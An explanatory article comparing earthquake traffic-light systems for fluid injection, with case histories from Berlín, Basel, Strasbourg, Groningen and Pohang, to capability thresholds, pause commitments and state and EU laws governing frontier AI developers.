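# Earthquake traffic-light systems and what they imply for AI capability thresholds and pauses

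## How earthquake traffic lights and AI pause thresholds work

Companies pump fluid into deep rock to release natural gas, dispose of wastewater and open up hot rock for geothermal power, and the pumping sometimes causes earthquakes. A traffic-light system is a rule for when the operator may continue, must adjust or must stop, based on the earthquakes observed. At green, the operator can keep pumping. At amber, which some regulators call yellow, the operator must act to reduce the risk, usually by pumping less. At red, the operator must stop pumping. Some rules allow it to restart later, while others end the operation.

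Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, have written similarly structured rules. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards or a halt. A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or deploying models under stated conditions. Earthquake traffic lights have been used in the field for more than twenty years, sometimes with bad results, while the AI rules date from 2023. Neither literature appears to draw on the other, so any lesson carried from earthquakes to AI is an inference, and its value depends on how similar the two kinds of rule are.

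### Why pumping can cause earthquakes

A fault is a crack along which two bodies of rock can slide past each other. Deep underground, tectonic forces push along the fault while the surrounding rock clamps it shut, and friction keeps the two sides from moving. Fluid in the pores and cracks of the rock pushes outward against that clamping. In the usual simplified form, a fault slips when

τ > μ(σ − p)

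where τ is the stress pushing along the fault, σ is the stress clamping it, p is the fluid pressure (seismologists call it pore pressure) and μ is the coefficient of friction. Injection raises p and so lowers the resistance on the right-hand side. A fault that was already close to slipping may then give way, although the stress pushing along it has not grown at all. Most of the energy was in the rock beforehand, so a modest injection can set off an earthquake out of all proportion to the work of the pumps.

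Pressure also spreads slowly outward through the cracks, over days or weeks, and keeps spreading after shut-in, when the operator stops injecting and closes the well.

Seismologists measure an earthquake's size by its magnitude, and two scales matter here. Local magnitude (M_L), which descends from Richter's original scale, is calculated from the height of the trace on a seismograph, corrected for distance. Moment magnitude (M_w) is calculated from the seismic moment, which is the area of fault that slipped multiplied by the distance it slipped and the stiffness of the rock. Both scales are logarithmic, so one extra unit means roughly ten times the ground motion on the instrument and about 32 times the energy. The two scales can give different values for the same small earthquake, and so can different analysts. One Canadian earthquake linked to hydraulic fracturing is listed at 3.9 in a regional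 catalogue and at 4.2 in a later study. If the red-light threshold were 4.0, the operator would have to stop pumping under the second value but not the first.

Small earthquakes greatly outnumber large ones, and they do so in a regular way that Gutenberg and Richter described:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

N is the number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more, a reflects how active the area is, and b (the b-value) is how steeply the number of earthquakes falls as magnitude rises. Suppose an injection causes 1,000 earthquakes of magnitude 0 or more. If b is 1, about 100 of them should reach magnitude 1, ten should reach magnitude 2 and one should reach magnitude 3. If b is 1.5, only about 32 should reach magnitude 1 and one should reach magnitude 2. An operator can therefore use the many small earthquakes to estimate the odds of a large one. But the relation doesn't predict the order in which they occur,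 so the magnitude 3 could come first.

### The first traffic light: Berlín, El Salvador

In 2003 Shell and LaGeo, the company that ran the Berlín geothermal field in El Salvador, began forcing water into a well there to crack open hot rock one to two kilometres down. The small earthquakes this caused were intended, since slip on the fractures lets water flow through them, but keeping them small was difficult. Bommer, Oates and colleagues (2006), in *Control of Hazard Due to Seismicity Induced by a Hot Fractured Rock*, described the control system that the project built and named it "traffic light".

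The team started with the damage that shaking could do to local houses. Two large natural earthquakes in early 2001 had damaged every adobe house in the surrounding communities and collapsed about half of them. No published guideline covered shaking from induced earthquakes, so the team borrowed from guidance on blasting, traffic and pile-driving and added curves for how adobe fails. They set their limits in peak ground velocity, the highest speed the ground reaches as it shakes, because it correlates better with damage than peak acceleration does and is almost as simple to determine.

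| Peak ground velocity (cm/s) | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Barely noticeable |
| 0.65 | Clearly noticeable, no damage |
| 1.3 | Disturbing, very light damage |
| 3.0 | Frightening, light damage |
| 6.0 | Alarming, damage to weak buildings |
| 12.0 | Severe shaking, damage |

The red zone began at 12 cm/s, the level of shaking at which the team expected building damage to start, and red was the signal to shut down the pumps. Amber covered shaking that people would notice but that was unlikely to damage anything, and it signaled caution and perhaps slower pumping. Green covered shaking too weak to notice, as well as somewhat stronger shaking if it was no more frequent than the area's natural earthquakes.

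The project had only three instruments for measuring strong shaking, but its seismograph network could locate and size an earthquake almost at once. So the team translated velocity into magnitude, using an equation fitted to 115 recordings of earlier Salvadoran earthquakes:

log₁₀(PGV) = −0.527 + 0.521 M_L − 1.058 log₁₀(R)

PGV is the peak ground velocity in cm/s and R is the distance from the earthquake's source in kilometres. For a PGV of 12 cm/s directly above an earthquake 2 km deep, the equation gives a magnitude of about 3.7. Recordings from the project later showed that the equation overestimated the shaking on Berlín's stiff ground. The revised equation gives about 4.0 for the same velocity, so the magnitude used to represent the same harm rose by 0.3.

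Both equations predict a median, and real earthquakes scatter widely around it. The scatter in the first equation was large enough that about one earthquake in six would shake the ground at least twice as hard as predicted. Bommer and colleagues did not build this scatter into the lights, but allowed for it by choosing velocity limits they regarded as conservative. How conservative the limits were is debatable, because the team's own curves showed damage to adobe houses starting at about 5 cm/s and affecting about 80% of them at 12 cm/s.

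A magnitude 4.4 earthquake in the field tested the limit on 16 September 2003, two weeks after the second of three injection periods ended. An instrument in a local school measured close to 16 cm/s, well into the red zone, but nobody reported damage. Bommer and colleagues point out that the school was built of reinforced masonry, which should withstand up to about 20 cm/s, that the other two instruments measured only 6.3 and 9.0 cm/s, and that the strong shaking lasted for a single cycle. In their account, shaking of 12 cm/s was necessary but not sufficient for damage.

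It is uncertain whether the injection caused this earthquake. The delay does not rule it out, because at some other sites, including the Rocky Mountain Arsenal in Colorado, the largest earthquake came after injection had stopped. But the source was almost 3 km from the well, on the far side of the field's production zone, and no trail of smaller earthquakes linked the two. If the injection did cause the earthquake, it was a trailing event, meaning one that occurs after injection has stopped.

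The traffic light stayed green throughout, so the design that later projects copied had never had to halt pumping. Pumping produced far fewer earthquakes than the team had expected, and the magnitude 4.4 earthquake fell outside the 54 days of injection that their published chart covers. Bommer and colleagues judged the system useful and effective, but wrote that the project had not fully tested it.

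### What every traffic light assumes

A system like this can work only if earthquakes grow gradually enough to pass through amber and red before they reach a harmful size, and if no larger earthquake follows once the pumps are off.

The Gutenberg-Richter relation gives some reason to doubt that magnitudes grow gradually. Suppose each earthquake is an independent draw from that distribution, with b equal to 1. Then, however large the old record was, one in ten record-setting earthquakes will beat it by at least one unit of magnitude, and one in a hundred will beat it by at least two. This increase over the previous record is called a magnitude jump, and a big one can skip the amber light. Real earthquakes may not behave like independent draws, and if magnitudes tend to climb as injection continues, the operator gets more warning than this simple model suggests.

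Earthquakes can continue after an operator stops injecting (shut-in), because pressure already in the rock can still reach faults that the injection had not yet disturbed. They usually become less frequent after shut-in, but they don't stop at once. Operators allow for this with a safety margin, a gap between the threshold that triggers the stop and the level of harm they want to avoid. The necessary width of that margin depends largely on the size and frequency of the earthquakes that follow shut-in, called trailing events. At Berlín, the red light was set at the level where damage was expected to begin, so any margin came from caution in estimating that level.

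### Thresholds for AI models

AI developers also have to stop before a harm that they cannot measure directly. No test can show the probability that a model will help somebody kill people with a pathogen. Developers can instead test for a proxy of that risk, such as whether the model answers difficult laboratory questions as well as an expert, or whether novices get further with it than without it.

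METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes how these rules are structured. One threshold in the version of Anthropic's policy then in force was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If testing indicates that a model has reached such a threshold, the developer must protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft and restrict what users can get it to do. The developer has to halt only if those safeguards are not ready, so most capability thresholds are closer to an amber light than a red one. The rules also depend on elicitation, the effort made to bring out the most a model can do in testing, because weak elicitation makes a model seem less capable than it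 is, just as a seismograph that reads low makes an earthquake seem smaller.

Capability is only one of the quantities on which a threshold can rest. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguished three, at different distances from the harm:

- **Compute thresholds** count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can measure and forecast this number before training begins, but it is a very imperfect proxy for danger. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.
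- **Capability thresholds** concern what the model can do. They track danger better than compute does and are easier to evaluate than risk itself, and Koessler and colleagues recommend them as the main trigger for safeguards or a pause.
- **Risk thresholds** state how much harm, at what probability, is too much. Other industries rely on them. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

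In principle, a risk threshold is the right kind to use because it concerns the harm itself. But estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to base decisions on, and a company that must keep its estimate below a limit has an incentive to produce a low one. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose that developers first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which AI capabilities would push risk above that level, and use those capabilities as the operating threshold.

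This is close to what the engineers did at Berlín when they worked back from damaged houses to ground velocity and from velocity to magnitude. The volume of water injected is even a rough counterpart to compute, because the total seismic moment released near the well rose closely in step with it. But the likeness is weakest in its most important part, the evidence connecting measurements to their effects. The engineers had 115 recordings for estimating how much shaking a given magnitude would produce, and they could correct the estimate within months when it proved wrong. No comparable data connects a model's test score to a number of deaths.

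Specialists disagree on how to use these thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts in the autumn of 2024. The experts widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system is too dangerous, and some warned that developers could game a compute threshold or that it could quickly become ineffective. They also agreed that a company should disclose when it has crossed a threshold, but disagreed on what else it should then do. The survey treated "red lines" as a separate category, for abilities that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards. These are the nearest AI equivalent of a red light that ends an operation.

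### Who can order a stop

For injected fluid, a regulator or a licence usually gives the red light its authority. In Helsinki, where a company stimulated a deep geothermal well, local authorities set the limit at about magnitude 2, according to PreventionWeb's *Improved risk management for geothermal systems*. Regulators of hydraulic fracturing have chosen very different levels: 0.5 in the United Kingdom, 1.0 in Ohio, 2.7 in California and 4.0 around Fox Creek in Alberta. Some systems have no legal force. The Berlín system was the project's own, and in its *Induced Seismicity Fact Sheet* (2026), the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, was still calling for governments to require such protocols for all next-generation geothermal projects.

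For AI, the arrangement is nearly the reverse. Law sets the compute thresholds, but these mostly determine which developers and models the rules cover. No regulator yet enforces a numerical risk threshold for frontier models. The capability thresholds, which could halt development or deployment, are mostly company policy. METR counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies by December 2025. Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. Anthropic, one of the eight, has since removed its pause commitment. Usually, the company sets the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the result crosses it.

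Three legal instruments now turn parts of these policies into duties.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and it requires the provider to evaluate the model and mitigate its risks. The European Commission enforces these duties, and companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Measure 4.1 of the Code, as METR quotes it, commits signatories to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. In the next measure, which comes closest to a pause, signatories commit to go on developing or supplying a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must mitigate the risks first or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary. Each signatory writes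 and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk.

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). It covers developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with over 10²⁶ operations. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), requires these developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they define and assess capability thresholds. The law sets no capability threshold of its own and does not require developers to pause. The state's Attorney General enforces it.

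New York's RAISE Act originally came closer to a red light. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). It would also have let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop. The governor signed the bill that December after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and she signed the amending act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amending act repeals the prohibition and the injunction clause and follows California's model of published frameworks (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

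The amended act contains one flat ban: a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers only ownership, addresses and contact details, so a developer can comply with this ban no matter how dangerous its model is. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

Both state laws thus hold a developer to its own framework, but neither requires a pause on grounds of risk. If the framework includes a promise to halt under certain conditions, breaking that promise is a violation. New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original act, and California's is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. For the smallest company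 that either law covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The developer may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, whereas an injection company under a regulator's red light cannot rewrite the rules that stopped it.

More state oversight is coming. On 17 November 2026, New York's Attorney General announced a unit dedicated to enforcing the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has enacted a law that, like the other two, is based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). It takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported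 in September that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". The RAISE Act as amended does not include one.

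## Basel and Strasbourg: the largest earthquakes came after shutdown

The Berlín project never had to use its red light. A geothermal project under the Swiss city of Basel copied the system, and in December 2006 its operator had to stop injecting. The largest earthquake came about five hours later. Near Strasbourg, the largest earthquake came almost six months after the operator had stopped injecting.

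### Basel, December 2006

The Deep Heat Mining project aimed to supply 6 megawatts of electricity, enough for about 10,000 households, and 17 megawatts of heat. The granite nearly five kilometres below Basel was hot enough but let hardly any water through. The operator, Geothermal Explorers, planned to force water in until thousands of tiny earthquakes had opened paths through about a cubic kilometre of the rock. The Berlín project had also used small earthquakes this way, but not beneath a city.

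Bachmann, Wiemer and colleagues summarise the Basel traffic light in *Statistical analysis of the induced Basel 2006 earthquake sequence* (2011). It had four levels, which depended on magnitude, peak ground velocity and the public's response. At green, injection continued as planned. At yellow, it could continue but not increase. At orange, the operator had to stop injecting and begin to "bleed off" the well, opening it so that pressurised water flowed back out. Red differed only in that the operator had to bleed the well down to the lowest pressure possible. Bachmann and colleagues describe the design as ad hoc and based mainly on expert judgment, though it followed the only precedent available.

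Pumping began on 2 December. According to the Swiss Seismological Service report *Induzierte Erdbeben im Nachgang des eingestellten Geothermieprojekts in Basel* (Wiemer, Tormann and colleagues, 2017), the operator raised the flow in steps to 3,300 litres a minute on the fifth day, at pressures of up to 296 bar. It had injected about 11,500 cubic metres by the time it stopped. The earthquakes became more frequent and larger as the flow rose.

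*Characterisation of the Basel 1 enhanced geothermal system* (Häring, Schanz and colleagues, 2008) is the operator's account. Most of the times given below for 8 December come from WordDisk's encyclopedia article *Induced seismicity in Basel*, which cites that paper. The last time comes from Bachmann and colleagues.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 03:06 | Magnitude 2.6 earthquake, yellow alert |
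| 04:04 | Operator reduces the flow |
| Morning | Further earthquakes above magnitude 2.0, orange alert |
| 11:34 | Operator stops injecting and shuts the well, keeping the pressure in |
| 15:46 | Magnitude 2.7 earthquake |
| 16:48 | Magnitude 3.4 earthquake |
| About 17:50 | Operator opens the well to bleed it off |

Accounts differ on whether the magnitude 2.6 earthquake set off the orange alert directly; Bachmann and colleagues say it did. The clock times may be an hour behind Basel's, since *Ground motion and macroseismic intensities of a seismic event* (Ripperger, Kästli and colleagues, 2009) gives 16:48 universal time for the largest earthquake. Neither point affects the order of events or the five-hour gap.

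The warning was not especially late by the system's standards. The yellow thresholds were magnitude 2.3 and a ground velocity of 0.5 millimetres per second, half the velocity the Berlín team had labelled barely noticeable. The first alert came more than eight hours before the stop, and the operator pumped more slowly for most of that time. But the largest earthquake after the stop was 0.8 magnitude units above the largest one before it, and released about 16 times as much energy.

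The shaking was modest, but it was enough to end the Basel project. The highest ground velocity among the stations that Ripperger and colleagues list was 1.4 cm/s, which means very light damage on the Berlín scale and is far below the Berlín project's red light at 12 cm/s. The operating company invited damage claims and received more than 2,000 reports, about 900 of them from within the city, or nearly 5% of its buildings. Most of the damage was small cracks in plaster. *Seismic Risk Analysis of the Basel Geothermal (EGS) Project* (Baisch and Martin, 2010) puts the insurer's payments at about 7 million Swiss francs, and other estimates of the cost range from 6 to 9 million.

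Three more earthquakes of about magnitude 3 or above followed in January and February 2007, and people in Basel felt all of them. The project stayed on hold while the canton commissioned a risk study. Swissinfo's *New findings bury Basel's geothermal plans* reported in 2009 that, according to the study, resuming the project and running it for 30 years could set off around 200 tremors, with magnitudes up to 4.5 and damage of up to 40 million francs. The canton cancelled the project because the operator could not show that restarting was safe.

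Bachmann and colleagues found that the operator's actions were consistent with its traffic light, but concluded that the system had not been sufficient. Häring and colleagues acknowledged that this way of opening up rock may inherently risk earthquakes that people can feel. Neither conclusion shows whether stopping helped. Continued pumping might have caused a larger earthquake, but this can't be checked because the operator stopped.

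### Strasbourg, 2019 to 2021

The Strasbourg case is harder to interpret because there were two groups of earthquakes and the operator stopped twice. Fonroche Géothermie had drilled two deep wells, GT1 and GT2, at Vendenheim, just north of the city, for its Geoven project. On 12 November 2019 an earthquake of about magnitude 3, centred some five kilometres south of the wells, shook Strasbourg. Emmanuelle Wargon, a French minister, later told the Assemblée nationale that the prefect, the state's representative in the region, had required the company to suspend work whenever an earthquake exceeded magnitude 2, and that the company had done so.

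The company denied causing that earthquake. A May 2022 report by an expert committee set up by the prefect attributed it to the injections, based on a "cluster of clues", according to the trade publication ThinkGeoEnergy. The company did not deny causing the earthquakes of 2020 and 2021, which were much closer to the wells.

After an outside review by two state institutes, the company began tests in the autumn of 2020. Strasbourg's earth-science observatory recorded earthquakes resuming around GT2 in September and becoming intense from October (EOST, 2021). On 4 December a magnitude 3.6 earthquake woke people in the city. It was 1.6 units above the level at which work had to stop, so an instrument would have recorded about 40 times the ground motion of an earthquake at the limit.

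Three days later, the prefect ordered an emergency stop (Préfecture du Bas-Rhin, *L'État mobilisé depuis samedi suite au séisme*, 2021). The company gradually reduced the circulation of water between the wells and stopped it completely on 2 January 2021. *La crise sismique induite à Strasbourg* (Schmittbuhl, Lambotte and colleagues, 2021) lists two more earthquakes above magnitude 3 in the same group, one of 3.3 on 22 January and one of 3.9 on 26 June. The second came 25 weeks after the complete stop and released almost three times as much energy as the earthquake that had led to the stop.

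Despite the long delay, the expert committee concluded that the June earthquake continued the sequence of December and January and was not a separate natural event, because its location and slip mechanism were similar to those of the earlier earthquakes. Préfecture du Bas-Rhin's *Géothermie : la préfète a réuni le comité de suivi du site géothermique* (2021) summarises the findings. The pressure in the rock had fallen since injection ended, but some of the excess remained. The committee said the area around GT2 was still unstable and did not rule out more earthquakes in the following months.

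By then the prefect had ordered the company to close the site permanently. ThinkGeoEnergy reported that an administrative court later ruled against her on that order. She had also suspended drilling and stimulation at three other geothermal sites in the area, one of them run by a different company, until their operators completed further studies.

At Strasbourg, the largest earthquake came months after shutdown, compared with hours at Basel. Unlike at Basel, a public authority ordered the shutdown. It had the power to make the company stop injecting, but the excess pressure was already in the ground.

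### Why earthquakes continue after the pumps stop

After shut-in, the fluid pressure p and the pushing stress τ in the slip condition, τ > μ(σ − p), can both keep rising on faults some distance from the well.

The pressure rises because water keeps moving. During injection the pressure is highest at the well and falls off with distance. Once the pumps stop, the pressure near the well starts to drop, but water still flows from where pressure is high to where it is low, and so the pressure further out continues to climb. The distance r that a pressure front has reached grows roughly with the square root of time:

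r ∝ √(Dt)

D is the hydraulic diffusivity, which measures how readily pressure spreads through the rock. Suppose a pressure front takes six days to reach 500 metres. It will then take 24 days to reach one kilometre and 54 days to reach one and a half. If the operator stops injecting on day six, the pressure at a fault a kilometre away will not yet have peaked.

The pressure rise weakens as it spreads, so it can move only faults that were already close to slipping. But it also reaches a greater length of fault, which means a larger area can slip at once. This is one reason a later earthquake can be larger than the earlier ones.

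Meanwhile, the earthquakes change τ. When a patch of fault slips, it sheds part of its load onto the unslipped rock around its edge. Thousands of small slips inside a reservoir therefore concentrate stress around its rim, where the pressure is also still arriving. This stress remains after the water drains away, so the rim can stay close to slipping for years, and a slight change in pressure may be enough to trigger it.

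Each earthquake can also trigger others directly, through the permanent change in stress it causes nearby and the temporary shaking from its waves. Seismologists had already built models of this to describe the aftershocks of natural earthquakes, and Bachmann and colleagues tested several on the Basel data. In the model that performed best, every earthquake could trigger others, and so could the rate of injection. This suggests that both processes were at work, although a statistical fit cannot show what happened on any particular fault.

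They also found that the decline after shut-in followed the law that describes natural aftershocks:

λ(t) = k / (t + c)^p

Here λ is the number of earthquakes per day, t is the time in days since injection ended, and k, c and p are constants fitted to the data (p is an exponent here, not pressure). With the Basel values of k = 86.6, c = 0.38 and p = 1.33, the formula gives about 56 earthquakes a day of magnitude 0.9 or more after one day, about four a day after ten days, and one about every five days after a hundred. The rate falls fast at first and then very slowly. Bachmann and colleagues estimated that Basel would take 31 years to return to its natural earthquake rate, with a range of 17 to 60 years.

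After injection stopped, there were fewer earthquakes, but a larger share of them were big. The b-value was 1.56 during injection, which implies that about one earthquake in 1,300 is at least two units of magnitude above the smallest ones counted. Afterwards it was 1.15, which implies about one in 200. The value during injection is less certain than it looks, however. Herrmann, Kraft and colleagues (2019), in *A Consistent High-Resolution Catalog of Induced Seismicity in Basel*, searched the old recordings again and found more than 280,000 earthquakes. They also found that the usual relation between size and number broke down during injection, but could not tell whether the cause was physical or whether small earthquakes had masked each other's signals on the instruments.

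A red light can stop the operator from adding more water, but it does nothing about the pressure already moving outward or the load that earlier slips have moved onto the rim. *Experience of induced seismicity in other geological settings and jurisdictions*, a review by the British oil and gas regulator, NSTA, cites a specialist, Maxwell, who doubts that even an early reaction reliably helps, because he thinks a fault that has begun to release its stored energy continues until it reaches a new balance. Ripperger and colleagues concluded from Basel that if the largest earthquakes tend to follow the end of pumping, an alarm that signals when to stop pumping is not a full solution. Two projects are far too few to show how often the largest earthquake comes after pumping ends.

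### Basel after the well was sealed

The operator left the Basel well open for more than four years after the magnitude 3.4 earthquake. In that time 4,330 cubic metres of water, over a third of what the operator had injected, flowed back to the surface. From 2008 to 2011 the earthquakes stayed below magnitude 0.9, the smallest magnitude the national network could reliably detect on its own.

In 2010 the project company, Geopower Basel, asked for permission to dismantle the well and close it at the top. Everyone who assessed the request expected the wellhead pressure to rise to between 12 and 17 bar, but they disagreed slightly about the consequences, as Wiemer and colleagues recount. The company expected no increase in earthquakes as long as the pressure stayed under 50 bar. It relied on the Kaiser effect, which means that rock that has already been under pressure tends to produce few earthquakes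 until the pressure exceeds its previous peak. The canton's consultants more or less agreed. The Swiss Seismological Service was less sure, because most of the recent earthquakes had been at the edge of the reservoir. It wrote that nobody could name a pressure below which earthquakes were impossible in that zone.

The canton allowed the closure on condition that monitoring continued and that the well would be reopened if earthquakes increased. The company sealed the well on 13 April 2011. Earthquakes became more frequent in 2012, when the wellhead pressure had reached only 4 or 5 bar, a tenth of the company's limit. Seven earthquakes of magnitude 0.9 to 1.8 followed in 2012 and 2013. After a quiet period, activity rose again from the middle of 2016, and that October an earthquake reached magnitude 1.9, too small for anyone to feel.

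The locations of the earthquakes are the best evidence of their cause. Most occurred at the northern and southern edges of the reservoir, and from January 2017 they spread north into rock that had been quiet since 2007 and some that had never been active. Ordinary aftershocks would be expected to fade without spreading, so Wiemer and colleagues judged that rising pressure was the plausible explanation. They could not completely exclude that the earthquakes would have increased even with the well open.

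The company's argument failed because the Kaiser effect applies only to rock that has already been under high pressure. The rock near the well had been exposed to nearly 300 bar, but the rock at the edge had not, and some faults there may have been so close to slipping that a few bar was enough to set them off.

In March 2017, more than ten years after six days of pumping at Basel, Wiemer and colleagues estimated the risk of further earthquakes over the next twelve months if nothing changed. They put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 2 or more at 55 to 85%, and of magnitude 3 or more at 10 to 30%. They recommended a controlled reopening of the well, and the authorities ordered it. Workers lowered the pressure in weekly steps between July and October 2017, according to *Basel Induced Seismicity* (Kraft, Herrmann and colleagues, 2018).

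The canton had at least written down in advance what would make it reverse the closure, and it had kept the instruments running. No one in Basel felt these earthquakes, so nobody would have noticed the change without the instruments. In *Managing Induced Seismicity Risks From Enhanced Geothermal Systems*, Zhou, Lanza and colleagues (2024) advise projects to manage earthquake risk at every stage, including after operators shut or abandon their wells.

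### The dispute over letting the water back out

If leftover pressure causes the later earthquakes, releasing it should prevent them. Operators can do this by flowback, opening the well so that the injected fluid returns to the surface, and they can speed it up by pumping. NSTA found specialist opinion "sharply divided" on immediate flowback. Some believe that it reduces the number and maximum size of the earthquakes, and others believe that it increases them. The effect may depend on the geology, according to the review.

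The argument for reopening the well starts with the slip condition, under which lowering p makes a fault less likely to slip. Wiemer and colleagues regard this as scientifically undisputed. They also point to St. Gallen, another cancelled Swiss geothermal project, where small pressure changes on a fault had caused many tiny earthquakes. When the operator drew water out during a production test, the earthquake rate fell very quickly towards zero. At Basel, earthquakes declined while the well was open and increased after it was closed. From their models and this record, Wiemer and colleagues expected reopening to cut the average earthquake rate by 50 to 90%, and they called lowering the pressure at the wellhead the only available way to reduce that rate.

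The Basel record is weak evidence that bleeding off a well reduces earthquakes. The operator began to bleed off the well about an hour after the magnitude 3.4 earthquake, and within four days the pressure at the bottom had fallen to that of an ordinary column of water. Three more earthquakes of about magnitude 3 still came one to two months later. Earthquake activity declined overall, but it followed the same curve as natural aftershocks, which fade without anyone opening a well.

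Basel also doesn't show what would have happened if the operator had released the pressure sooner. In Bachmann and colleagues' summary of the traffic light, bleeding-off begins at the orange level, but the well stayed shut, with the pressure held in, for the five hours between the stop and the largest earthquake. Opening it at 11:34 might have prevented that earthquake, or it might have made no difference, because a drop in pressure has to spread outward through the rock just as the rise did, and five hours is a short time for it to reach the faults at the edge.

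That delay may explain some of the disagreement. Flowback lowers the pressure quickly near the well, but pressure at the rim can keep rising for a while after the well is opened, and Wiemer and colleagues warned that it might still reach a fault that had not yet moved. They noted that the decline at Basel between 2007 and 2011 was mostly in the central zone near the injection point, and they expected a substantial reduction after reopening to take months or years. They thought it rather unlikely that reopening would itself cause an increase, but advised against abrupt changes in pressure. The evidence therefore supports slow flowback as a way to reduce a reservoir's seismicity over years, but it has not been shown to work as an emergency measure in the hours after a red light.

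### Groningen after closure

Earthquakes can also continue after an operation that injected nothing stops, as at the Groningen gas field in the Netherlands. Companies extracted gas there from 1963, which lowered the pressure in the reservoir, whereas the pressure rose at Basel and Strasbourg. The rock compacted, and this changed the stress on the faults in and around the reservoir. Residents had filed more than 267,000 damage claims by early 2023, and the Dutch government closed the field permanently in April 2024.

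In 2025 an earthquake of magnitude 3.4 struck at Zeerijp, one of the largest ever recorded in the Groningen gas field. In *An Adapted Båth's Law Framework for Assessing Trailing Seismicity*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Schmal (2026) adapted a statistical method made for injection and found that the earthquake fell within the range expected from the field's earlier record. Such late earthquakes probably happen because stress continues to shift through the reservoir after production ends, as pressure and compaction adjust. The largest earthquake linked to Dutch gas production, however, was a magnitude 3.6 that struck while the Groningen field was still producing.

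## Pohang: warnings that did not stop the project

At Basel and Strasbourg, pumping stopped after a strong earthquake, and a stronger one followed. At Pohang, a port on South Korea's south-east coast, a geothermal project set off an earthquake of about magnitude 3 in April 2017. The developer paused for less than four months and then made two more injections. On 15 November 2017, about two months after the second, a magnitude 5.5 earthquake struck the city.

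### Two wells and five injections

The project began in December 2010 and aimed to generate one megawatt of electricity. It needed two wells, one to carry water down to hot granite more than four kilometres below the surface and one to bring it back up. To connect them, the developer planned to open fractures by injecting water at high pressure, as at Basel. Engineers call such an injection a stimulation. According to *Findings and Lessons Learnt from Hydraulic Stimulations for Pohang Enhanced Geothermal Systems* (Min, Park and colleagues, 2023), crews finished the well PX-1 in 2013, but a pipe got stuck in it, and in 2016 they drilled a new lower section off to one side. They drilled PX-2 in 2015, and the two wells ended about 600 metres apart.

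The earliest warning came in November 2015, before any stimulation, when drilling mud leaked out of PX-2 into the rock and a burst of small earthquakes followed. The mud had entered the fault that would break two years later. Westaway (2021), in *Extrapolation of populations of small earthquakes to predict consequences*, takes the burst as a sign that the fault was already close to slipping. But the project's own seismographs were not yet running, and nobody noticed the earthquakes until researchers searched the old recordings of a permanent station ten kilometres away. Britain requires monitoring to start at least a year before injection, and Westaway thinks the same rule at Pohang would have revealed the burst and led to a thorough review of the project.

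Min and colleagues list the five stimulations that followed:

| Date | Well | Water injected (m³) | Highest pressure at wellhead (MPa) | Largest earthquake (M_L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Feb 2016 | PX-2 | 1,970 | 89.2 | 1.7 |
| Dec 2016 | PX-1 | 3,907 | 27.7 | 2.2 |
| Mar–Apr 2017 | PX-2 | 2,831 | 88.8 | 3.2 |
| Aug 2017 | PX-1 | 1,756 | 22.8 | 1.8 |
| Sep 2017 | PX-2 | 2,335 | 84.6 | 1.7 |

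The pressures in PX-2 were about three times the highest pressure at Basel.

People in Pohang felt the earthquake of 15 April 2017. Its magnitude is 3.1 in the prosecutors' account, 3.2 in the table above and 3.3 on the moment scale. When the developer resumed pumping in August, it used PX-1 and a gentler method that varied the flow in cycles. It later let out roughly as much water as it had put in. In September it returned to PX-2, the well linked to the April earthquake, and pumped at nearly the same pressure as before. That stimulation caused no earthquake larger than magnitude 1.7.

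### What the earthquake did

Korean officials list the November earthquake at magnitude 5.4, and its moment magnitude was 5.5. A natural earthquake near Gyeongju, to the south, had been slightly larger the year before. Pohang's did about six times as much damage because it was shallow and hit the centre of a city, according to the government's white paper, *2017 포항지진 백서*. The white paper records 135 casualties, 1,797 people displaced to shelters, damage to about 30,000 facilities, and losses of 85 billion won. The government postponed the national university entrance exam, which was due the next day.

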